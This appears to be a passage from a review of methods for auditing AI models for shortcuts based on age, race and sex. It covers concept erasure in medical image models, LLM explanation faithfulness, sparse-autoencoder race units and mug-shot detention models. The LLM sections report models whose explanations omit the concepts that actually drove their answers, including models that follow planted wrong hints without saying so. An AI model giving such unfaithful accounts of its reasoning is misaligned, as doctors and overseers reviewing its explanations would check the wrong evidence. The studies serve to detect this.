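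| Effusion | RAD-DINO, DINOv2-B, DINOv2-L | 0.013, 0.022, 0.016 | Within 0.001 of zero | Within 0.001 of zero |

Erasure reduced accuracy in all 12 settings before matching. The losses were largest on PAPILA, which has only 420 eyes and whose healthy volunteers were younger than its patients. For RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million retinal images, the loss was 0.057, and it disappeared after Sharma matched 79 pairs by age. Classifiers trained on the matched eyes still had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, while age and sex alone predicted glaucoma no better than guessing. The models therefore also detected signs of glaucoma that did not depend on age.

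When Sharma matched patients on age alone, a consistent excess remained for RETFound on ODIR-5K and for all three models of enlarged hearts. An auditor who matched only on age would have wrongly concluded that these diseases look like ageing. The excess disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex, which the chest models encode almost perfectly. Any other unmatched characteristic that correlates with both the disease and the erased directions could cause the same mistake, and Sharma did not match patients on hospital or camera.

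Sharma attributes all 12 losses to shortcuts. Under the paper's counting rule, strictly applied, two of the chest results are inconclusive because the excess was positive in 12 of the 20 pairings for one and 17 for the other, but both excesses were smaller than 0.001.

A larger study of chest X-rays also suggests that reliance depends on the link between a characteristic and the diagnosis. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) erased 24 characteristics, one at a time, from six models. Sex was the easiest to read from the models, with an AUC of 0.942, but erasing it reduced performance by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but erasing it caused the largest loss, 0.018. Erasing age reduced performance by 0.012. The strength of the statistical link between a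 characteristic and an X-ray finding explained about half the variation in losses, and how well the models encoded the characteristic explained almost none of the rest.

### Experiments with known answers

Finding no overlaps is informative only if the test can detect one, so Sharma altered real data to make the correct answer known. Choosing younger healthy patients for the ODIR-5K comparison widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years and raised RETFound's loss from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess after age matching hardly changed, which is correct because the disease looked the same.

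Sharma then invented diseases whose labels depended on true age and on an unrelated direction in the activations. The test should have found no overlap, and it found none in six trials with RETFound. In three of six trials with DINOv2, however, it wrongly found an overlap, with a false excess of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore takes 0.005 as the smallest excess that the test can reliably detect.

To create a true overlap between disease and age, Sharma shifted the activations of sick patients toward greater age. On chest X-rays, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raised the loss on all patients from 0.023 to 0.048 and produced an excess of 0.010, which the test detected. On ODIR-5K, the same shift raised the loss from 0.022 to 0.081 but produced an excess of only 0.004, and doubling the shift raised the excess to 0.007. According to Sharma, the excess is small because the classifier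 rebuilds most of the erased signal from correlated directions. The test detected nothing when Sharma instead defined an invented disease by an image's position along the age direction.

These figures weaken the verdict for glaucoma on ODIR-5K. The test could not reliably detect a planted overlap that added 0.059 to the loss, and the real losses were only 0.008 to 0.022, so an undetected overlap could account for them. The verdict for enlarged hearts is better supported because a planted overlap that added only 0.025 was clearly visible. Sharma calls the test conservative because the excess understates a real overlap. But when the test misses an overlap altogether, its verdict is a shortcut, even though the cause may be sound biology.

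### Age after erasure and fine-tuning

Erasing these directions does not remove all information about age. Suppose an activation is 0 for younger patients and either −1 or 1, equally often, for older ones. Both groups average 0, so there is no difference to subtract, but a classifier that uses distance from zero can identify the older patients perfectly. Sharma also used LEACE, a method that provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the erased concept, and linear classifiers then did no better than chance. On ODIR-5K, a small neural network could still tell from RETFound's activations whether a patient was 60 or older, with an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.722 before erasure. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found that a nonlinear classifier could still identify sex in chest X-ray models with an AUC of 0.994. A developer who has erased age and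 checked the result with a linear probe might therefore unknowingly pass information about age to a more flexible disease model.

Further training can also strengthen reliance on age. Hospitals would normally fine-tune a foundation model, which means training some of its layers for a particular task. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on PAPILA three times, and its AUC for glaucoma barely changed. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The gap between the AUC on all eyes and the AUC on age-matched eyes, a measure that requires no erasure, also grew from 0.042 to about 0.10, so more of the same accuracy came from differences in age. On the larger ODIR-5K collection, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.827 to about 0.91, and almost none of the gain depended on age. The collections differ in both size and age balance, and the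 experiment did not separate the effects of the two.

An ophthalmologist who did not know the scores or ages also looked at the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest glaucoma scores and the ten with the lowest. The high-scoring group was 15 years older on average, but its cup-to-disc ratio, which measures the hollow in the optic disc that glaucoma enlarges, was about the same (0.35 compared with 0.37). This suggests that the score followed age rather than disease. But the high-scoring photographs were also of worse quality, so the model may have been responding to blur or haze that is more common in older eyes.

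### Whether age is a legitimate reason

Sharma treats the shortcut as a fairness problem because a model that uses it will flag healthy people for looking old. But doctors routinely consider how common a disease is among patients of a given age. In the earlier example, 30% of older people and 10% of younger people had the disease. Suppose one person from each group has optic discs that look the same, and this appearance is three times as common in sick people as in healthy ones. The older person's odds of disease rise from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of 56%. The younger person's odds rise from 10:90 to 30:90, or 25%. Both estimates are correct, and a doctor who refers patients above 50% would refer only the older person.

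Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so a model that flagged both equally often would have to make mistakes. They cite a proof that if a model flags two groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is. If a disease affects two groups differently, making the model's activations look the same for both may even require it to treat similar patients differently.

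The clinician's argument justifies using age only when the model has learned the right base rate. In PAPILA, glaucoma affected 6 to 7% of eyes in people under 60 and 42 to 47% in people aged 70 or over. These figures depend on whom the researchers recruited, and a screening clinic that relied on them would overestimate the difference in risk between young and old. Brown and colleagues also accept the use of age or sex where it reflects disease risk among the patients a model will serve. They call it stereotyping when a model gives these characteristics too much weight and neglects more direct clinical evidence.

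Even when a model uses the correct base rate for age, a doctor who treats its score as evidence from the image alone will count age twice. The older person's odds before the photograph were about four times the younger person's. If the model's score includes that difference and the doctor adjusts for age again, the ratio of their odds becomes about 15.

Reliance on age can also harm younger patients, whose disease a model may miss because it is rare at their age. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* reports underdiagnosis rates of 0.63 to 0.80 among patients aged 18 to 40, about twice those in the comparison group. In Askari and Golnari's study, diseased chests were more likely to be classed as healthy in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. Erasing age, sex and race reduced this gap from 0.167 to 0.054 in one model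 and lowered its AUC by about 0.02. But among patients aged 80 and over, whose disease had been missed slightly less often than the largest group's, the gap reversed from −0.027 to 0.035, because the model could no longer use the higher base rate of disease at that age.

Yeonsu Kim and colleagues found no such benefit when they erased age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together. Accuracy fell by 0.026, and the gaps between age groups did not narrow on average. The results may differ partly because Askari and Golnari counted missed cases at a fixed threshold, whereas Kim and colleagues compared AUCs calculated within each group. If a model adds the same amount to every older patient's score, more of them cross the threshold, but their ranking within the group stays the same, so the group's AUC would not reveal that kind of reliance.

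The matched test can show that a loss came from the link between age and disease in a data set, but not whether a model should use that link. By Sharma's definition, even a model that applied a perfectly accurate base rate would be using a shortcut. Sharma presents cataract, which is strongly related to age, as a disease that the models detect without a shortcut, because they scored at least 0.955 even on age-matched eyes. But erasure lowered their scores by 0.010 to 0.012 on all eyes and by almost nothing after matching, the same pattern that counts as a shortcut for glaucoma. The two diseases differ in how well the models could detect them without age.

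Brown and colleagues count the use of a characteristic as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. To test for this, they trained 125 networks to detect effusion, varied how strongly each encoded age, and checked whether stronger encoding was associated with larger differences in error rates between ages. The correlation was 0.22 on the original data and 0.67 when they exaggerated the age gap, but it was not significant when they balanced the ages. In the data for a skin model, acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the others. The model's error rates varied widely with age, but the amount of age information it encoded made no significant difference to this unfairness, which probably had another cause, such as too few examples of acne in older people. Users of this test still have to decide what improvement is considerable and which measure of fairness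 to apply.

The answer may also differ between characteristics. Brown and colleagues regard race as a social construct and treat any use of it in their heart model as a likely shortcut, but they expect age to have some biological connection to many diseases. Sex can affect an image through anatomy, hormones or differences in care, and Petersen and colleagues ask which of these a fair model should ignore.

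Developers can avoid counting age twice by training a model on matched patients, so that its score reflects the image, and letting the doctor add the local base rate. In the example, the model's score would show that the optic disc triples the odds for both people. But if a disease looks different in older patients, or is harder to see in them, the same mark on an image should count for more in one age group than in another. The model then needs information about age to interpret the image correctly, even if its score leaves out how common the disease is at each age.

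## Language models answering clinical questions

An image model outputs only a score, so auditors have to infer the reasons for it from the model's activations or from tests with altered pictures. A language model can also explain its answer in words a doctor would use. Auditors then need to check both which concepts influenced the answer and whether the explanation names them. A model can pass one check and fail the other. If it recommends less pain relief because a patient is Black, and its explanation includes this, the explanation is faithful but the recommendation breaks the norm. If it relies on a legitimate sign but its explanation cites a different one, the recommendation may be sound, but a doctor who reviews the explanation will check the wrong evidence.

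In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) designed a test that covers both parts. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

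### Causal concept faithfulness

The test compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the causal effect, which measures how much the model's answers change when the concept changes. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and let *x*′ be the same question with a different value for concept *C*. The causal effect is

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over all *x*′ of Σ *P*(*y* | *x*′) ln[*P*(*y* | *x*′) / *P*(*y* | *x*)]

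where the sum runs over the possible answers. This sum, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model chooses treatment A 80% of the time and treatment B 20% of the time, and after an edit it chooses each half the time. The effect is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. An effect of 0.32 would mean that B's share had risen to about 56%.

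The second number is the explanation-implied effect, EE(*x*, *C*), which is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question:

*F*(*x*) = correlation between CE(*x*, *C*) and EE(*x*, *C*)

A score of 1 means the model cites concepts more often the more they matter, and a negative score means it tends to cite the ones that matter less. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual question scores.

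Matton and colleagues applied the test by having GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, rewrite the question to change one of them, and judge which concepts each explanation presented as reasons. For medical questions, the edits only removed information, because the researchers could not judge how a small change in a clinical value should affect the answer. They collected 50 answers to each version and, because 50 answers give noisy estimates, used a statistical model that pooled information across similar concepts.

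### An emergency-room question

The medical questions came from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. In one, a 19-year-old woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, and the model has to choose the best long-term treatment. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
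|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Age | 0.09 | 0% |
| Belief that she is fat | 0.07 | 100% |
| Vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Collapse at practice | 0.05 | 84% |
| Fluid given in the ambulance | 0.05 | 0% |
| Eating disorder | 0.04 | 100% |
| Gender | 0.03 | 0% |

The patient's mental status had by far the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude never cited it. When the researchers removed the words describing her as alert and oriented, Claude's most common answer changed from cognitive behavioural therapy to inpatient psychiatric care. Matton and colleagues note that this effect may be medically appropriate, because an alert patient is less likely to need a hospital bed. But Claude's explanation is misleading, because a doctor reading it would conclude that the decision depended on her vital signs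 and had nothing to do with her mental state.

The faithfulness score for this question was −0.27, with a 90% credible interval (a range that contains the true value with 90% probability, given the statistical model) of −0.75 to 0.22. The raw correlation between the two columns is −0.33, but it would be 0.21 without mental status, so the sign of the score depends on a single omission. No concept had an effect above 0.04 on the other two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so their scores of −0.07 and 0.13 depend on differences of a few hundredths.

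The low effect of the eating disorder is also suspicious, since the whole question is about it. Matton and colleagues suggest that Claude could still infer anorexia from the refused meals and her beliefs about her weight after they removed the diagnosis. Any test that removes one concept at a time has this problem. If a model diagnoses a disease whenever at least one of two signs is present, and a patient has both, removing either sign leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Both signs then have an effect of 0, and an honest explanation that cites them looks unfaithful. Redundancy cannot explain a large effect that the explanations omit, so omissions such as Claude's are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than citations of concepts that seem to have no effect.

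### Scores on medical and social questions

Matton and colleagues tested each model on 30 medical questions and on 30 questions adapted from a test of social bias.

| Model | Medical questions (90% interval) | Social bias questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |

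The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by score, but the scores suggest that the models' medical explanations were only loosely related to what influenced their answers. Explanations for other questions had omissions like the one in the emergency-room case. In one question, a man arrived confused and cold from an apartment with open windows, and the model had to identify which drug was responsible. The cold apartment had an effect of 1.32 on Claude's answers, the largest of any concept in the question, but only 16% of Claude's explanations cited it.

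The social bias questions ask the model to choose between two people on weak evidence. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and the model has to say which is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed mentions of the men's wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never cited it. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements when social identity is mentioned, and that its explanations concealed this.

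GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score on these questions, but its omissions may have been the most harmful, because its explanations more often left out an actual bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out a precaution. An auditor therefore needs to know which concepts a model's explanations leave out as well as its overall score. Instructing the models to avoid stereotypes didn't make their explanations more faithful, and it lowered GPT-3.5's score.

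In the medical questions, demographic concepts had little effect on the GPT models' answers, and the models' explanations rarely cited them. Explanations can also overstate demographic influence. On a question about a heart attack, 30% of Claude's explanations gave the patient's race as a reason, though race had an effect of only 0.02.

These results depend on how well GPT-4o edited the questions. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited medical questions and found errors in 10%, such as a concept that remained elsewhere in the text. They also checked the edits behind each example they discuss, so the errors mainly affect the overall scores. Doctors could check edits on a larger scale. *MedEinst* (2026) describes 5,383 pairs of clinical cases that differ in a few decisive details. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 pairs, and 96.1% met their standards for plausibility, logic and small edits.

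### A race unit in Gemma 2

Editing a question shows that a concept matters but not how the model represents it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked inside two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 2 billion or 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of units, nearly all of them zero for any given word. If *h* is the model's activations and *z* the list of units, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations as

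*h* ≈ *Wz* + *b*

where each column of *W* is the direction in the activations that belongs to one unit. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active units. A unit then often responds to one recognisable topic, and an auditor can find topics without collecting examples of each in advance, as concept activation vectors require.

Each autoencoder had about 16,000 units. To find the ones linked to race, Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge summaries of Black and white patients through the models and recorded each unit's highest value in each summary. They then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these values, with a penalty that pushed it to use few units. In both models, the unit that the probe weighted most heavily responded to mentions of African American identity. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, yet this unit alone predicted the patient's race with an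 AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

The unit also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More troublingly, it responded to "incarceration", "cocaine", gunshot wounds and altercations with police. Ahsan and Wallace report similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI.

The units came with public labels based on general text, and some of these labels were wrong for medicine. One unit labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacement, and another labelled as highway development responded to blood flow, apparently because of words like "bypass". An auditor who searched the public labels for surgical concepts would have missed both. Ahsan and Wallace had another language model write new labels from hospital notes.

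It is unclear how much of the association comes from the way doctors write about their patients. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) compared an older clinical model with the hospital notes it was trained on. "Refused" appeared about twice as often in the notes of Black patients as in those of white patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Of 32 significant differences between groups, 21 went in the opposite direction to the frequencies in the notes. Soetan concludes that the model mostly created the associations itself. But if each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

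### Steering the prediction of belligerence

Steering means changing a model's activations while it works and observing how its output changes. Ahsan and Wallace raised the race unit, *r*, by a multiple α of the highest unit value in the list, and then rebuilt the activations:

*z′ᵣ* = *zᵣ* + α*z*(max), *h′* = *Wz′* + *b*

Each model was given 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. It had to state the patient's race first, then answer yes or no and give its reasoning. When the unit associated with Black patients was raised, the smaller model described every patient as Black and the larger one 78% of them. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a unit associated with white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

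Neither model's written reasoning contained any term related to race. In one example, the smaller model first wrote that the note did not mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After steering, it wrote that the patient was African American and at risk, but it attributed the risk to stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication without citing race.

The figures of 0.51 and 0.80 measure how far steering can push the models, not how much race matters in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace set the steering strength by comparing the share of "yes" answers with a measure of how unnatural the text had become, which favours strengths that produce many "yes" answers. The unit is also an imperfect stand-in for race. It responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so raising it may directly suggest violence as well as suggest that the patient is Black. The experiment still shows that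 the model's representation of Black patients is mixed with violence, which no medical norm could justify, but it cannot show what would happen if a doctor changed only the patient's race.

### Removing race from the answers

Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether turning off the race unit would reduce bias. In a simple task, each model wrote 500 short fictional cases of patients with a given condition. The table gives the share of cases with a Black patient when there was no intervention, when the prompt warned against stereotypes, and when the race unit was set to zero.

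| Condition | Model | No intervention | Prompt | Unit set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting the unit to zero reduced the share more than the prompt did. The correct share is above zero, however, because the two pregnancy and gynaecological conditions are more common among Black women.

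The more realistic tasks used real hospital notes and written scenarios about pain relief. The researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical text and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no". All five combinations of task and model showed a significant racial gap. The largest was for uterine fibroids in the larger model, where the Black version raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 0.51. This multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.67, enough to raise a 30% chance of "yes" to 42%. The higher rate of fibroids among Black women does not justify the gap, because the researchers prompted the model for evidence in the patient's own history. In the other combinations, the odds differed by a factor of about 1.2. On pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

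Ahsan and Wallace then set all the units related to race to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by at most 2.9%, and reduced the racial gap slightly in two combinations and not at all in the other three. Doing the same in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five combinations, although for cocaine abuse it reversed the gap, leaving the model more inclined to say "yes" for white patients.

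The researchers suggest that in complex cases a model spreads race across many units and mixes it with clinical concepts. If so, removing race would also remove medical information, a problem that concept erasure also has in image models. No race unit had an effect greater than about 0.07 on any task, so an auditor who examined only these units would have missed most of the gap that a one-word edit exposed. The method can also fail to find a unit at all. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) report such a failure with the newer Gemma 3 in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. The model treated mortgage applicants of different races alike but carried racial information that could reverse its decisions when amplified.

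### Newer models and idle reasons

The main models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, but in 2026 several teams ran related tests on newer ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 86 to 92% of them correctly. Each model wrote up to five steps of reasoning and supported each step with a quotation from the question. When the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases.

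Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 questions on six models, most of them smaller. Removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones, and was lower when a model gave the same answer consistently. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

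Redundant evidence could explain much of this. A well-written exam case has several signs pointing to the right answer, so a model that uses the evidence correctly should keep its answer when one sign is removed. Chance could explain part of the difference between right and wrong answers. If a model chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time on a hard question, two answers to the same unedited question would differ 32% of the time, so removing a concept with no effect would often appear to change the answer. Matton and colleagues avoided this by comparing 50 answers before and after each edit. The worked example from Bolla and colleagues also counts DiGeorge syndrome as an influential concept, although the model inferred that diagnosis and the printed case does not mention it.

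### Newer models and omitted reasons

Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues gives firmer evidence, because the influence was large and the researchers introduced it themselves. They added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74 to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. About half of Claude's explanations mentioned the hint, while GPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers counted these mentions with a program that searched for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones. Although Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, Claude still followed wrong hints 80% of the time.

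A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was B, the models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2% of the time. Earlier work had found that language models were susceptible to this kind of pattern. Newer models may no longer be, or the medical questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter.

Hints and answer patterns are influences that a researcher already suspects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for unsuspected ones. A language model reads a sample of cases and proposes concepts that might affect the decision, and a program then adds each concept to some cases and removes it from others. The program reports a concept if the tested model's decisions change significantly and the model cites the concept in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. In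 hiring decisions by seven models, the search found unmentioned effects of race and gender of about 3 to 5 percentage points, mostly in favour of Black or female applicants, and an effect of Spanish fluency that earlier manual studies had not covered. The study did not include medical decisions, but the method needs only a model's answers, so auditors could apply it to commercial clinical systems.

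In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested the effect of race and sex directly by placing phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before 150 MedQA questions. They gave the questions to the six models from their other study. The models' answers differed from those they gave without a phrase in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the models in the other study gave the same answer in about 88% of repeated runs on average, so two runs on an identical question would disagree at least 12% of the time.

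MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was more consistent, giving the same answer in 96% of runs. Chance alone would therefore change at most about 8% of its answers, but 16% changed, so the added phrase probably affected them. But the phrase also gave an age, even when the question was about a newborn, so the changes may have had little to do with race or sex. Purkayastha and colleagues call the test a stress test for this reason. A phrase with the same age but no race or sex would have made a better comparison.

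### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. They object to tests that change one concept at a time, because models may combine concepts in complex ways. They also found that Matton and colleagues' editing method produced medically inconsistent patients from breast cancer records. Their own test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a similar patient. For example, if the explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

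The observers were five other language models. They predicted each model's answer for a second case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The second cases were real records that differed from the first in one or two features, so no language model had to invent patients. The gain ranged from 11 to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tested on seven data sets, three of them medical. By data set, it was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

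Much of this gain may come from the explanations being plausible. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain (31.7% compared with 35.9% for the GPT-5 family). The models may decide for similar reasons, in which case a borrowed explanation could still be accurate. But only the remaining tenth is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack. In 5 to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For breast cancer, this was most likely when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy.

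Explanations can improve an observer's predictions on average and still omit the concept that decided a particular case, as Claude's did in the emergency-room question. A hospital choosing between models might care most about the average, but a norm against relying on race applies to every patient. The records Mayne and colleagues used were much simpler than hospital notes, with only a few features each, sorted into broad categories.

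### Training models to name what influenced them

Developers might reduce omissions by rewarding models for complete explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts a factor into a prompt and checks whether the model's decision changes. The method rewards the model for mentioning the factor in its explanation if the decision changed, and for leaving it out if the decision didn't change.

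Such a reward targets the failure that Afolabi and colleagues found with hints, but its yes-or-no definition of influence could cause problems in medicine. A second abnormal blood test may make a correct diagnosis more certain without changing it. *I* would then be 0 and the model would lose its reward for mentioning the test, even though a doctor checking the diagnosis would want to know about it.

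## Mug shots and judges' decisions to jail

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Most cases take two to four months, though some take up to a year, and a jailed defendant may lose a job. The defendant has not been convicted, so detention needs a special justification. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in a 1987 Supreme Court case, quoted in lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute, that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial a "carefully limited exception". By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again if released. The charge and the criminal record matter because they help predict that risk, but how tidy the defendant looks should not affect the decision.

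Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that judges' decisions varied with the defendant's appearance. They trained a neural network to predict from a mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant. Risk scores such as COMPAS instead predict what the defendant will do. They built the network to study judges, not to advise them, and trained a separate model to predict the risk of rearrest. In a report on a seminar by Mullainathan, Yanduo Chen describes the mismatch between the two models as the key finding, because factors other than risk helped predict judges' decisions.

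### What the face predicts

The data covered arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, from January 2017 to January 2020. The sheriff's office posts mug shots and arrest records online, and the researchers linked these to court decisions and past convictions. They trained the network on 22,696 cases and reported their main results on another 9,604. They set aside 19,009 more until a journal had accepted the paper. In the main test set, about 70% of defendants were Black, 78% were men, and judges detained 23.3%.

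The network that received only the photograph had an AUC of 0.625. A model that also received the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. Guessing gives 0.5, so the photograph alone provided 0.125 of the 0.280 improvement over guessing, or 44.6%. The photograph explained only about 3% of the variation in judges' decisions and the fuller model about 11%, so the photograph's share by this measure was 27%. Both shares are relative to the little that the fuller model could predict. Part of the photograph's contribution also overlaps with the other variables, since a photograph shows a person's sex and approximate age.

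The table compares detention rates between groups of defendants. The last two features come from the procedure described below.

| Groups compared (higher detention rate first) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top and bottom quarters of the face-based prediction | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Violent and nonviolent arrests | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarters of skin tone | 4.3 |
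| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |

The 20.4-point gap is much larger than the 4.8-point gap for violent arrests, but the two are not fully comparable. The first compares only the top and bottom quarters of defendants, ranked by a score trained to predict detention, while the second divides all defendants by whether the arrest was for a violent crime.

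Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether the network had only rediscovered influences that researchers already knew about. Paid workers rated the photographs for skin tone and for four impressions that earlier psychology had linked to judgements of faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other workers looked at pairs of mug shots and guessed which defendant a judge had detained, and they were right 51.4% of the time. All these features, together with age, sex and race, explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex alone explained 19.5%. Not all of the remaining variation was error, because holding the known features constant only reduced the link between the prediction and judges' actual decisions from 0.70 to 0.62. The network had found something else in the photographs that helped to predict detention.

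### Turning a prediction into pairs of faces

Heatmaps could not show what it was. When the researchers trained a network to predict age from the mug shots, its heatmap highlighted almost the whole face. Heatmaps also don't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction.

The researchers instead altered faces and let people compare the results, as dermatologists had compared altered photographs of skin lesions. Changing pixels only to raise the prediction soon produces an image that no longer looks like a face. To avoid this, they trained a generative adversarial network on the mug shots. It has a generator, which makes synthetic images, and a second network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As both improve, the generator learns to produce realistic mug shots.

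The generator *G* turns a list of numbers *z* into a face, and the detention network *m* gives that face a predicted chance of detention. Morphing starts from a random *z* and repeatedly moves it a small distance η in the direction that raises the prediction most:

*z*(new) = *z* + η∇*m*(*G*(*z*))

Subtracting the step instead lowers the prediction. Each new *z* still produces a face, and neighbouring values of *z* should produce similar faces, so the faces at the two ends should differ mainly in whatever affects the prediction. In one pair, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for one face and 41% for the other. Morphing can reveal only features that the generator can draw. If the generator cannot draw scars, for example, morphing cannot show that scars matter.

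The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew the answer. Workers shown pairs of faces morphed by age picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

### Why other people name the difference

Ludwig and Mullainathan did not themselves name the differences in the detention pairs. If two experienced researchers had proposed a feature after looking at the faces, nobody could have told whether it came from the network or from their own imagination. They compare this danger to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in inkblots.

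They therefore showed 54 paid workers 50 morphed pairs each. For each pair, the workers guessed which face had the higher chance of detention, then learned whether they were right. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. They then described the differences in their own words. Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the descriptions into categories, and a description counted only if at least two agreed on its category. Nearly 40% of the workers mentioned how well-groomed the person looked, using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy".

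The agreement did not depend on a few memorable pairs. The researchers compared workers who had named grooming with others who had seen mostly different pairs. Of the others, 31% also named grooming, against 35% of all workers in that analysis.

The workers might have agreed on the name because they shared a stereotype about criminals, so the next step was to test it on real photographs. Another 343 workers rated the mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, without using the network's predictions. The predicted probability of detention was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in grooming. This is a correlation, so the network could have been responding to something that accompanies grooming.

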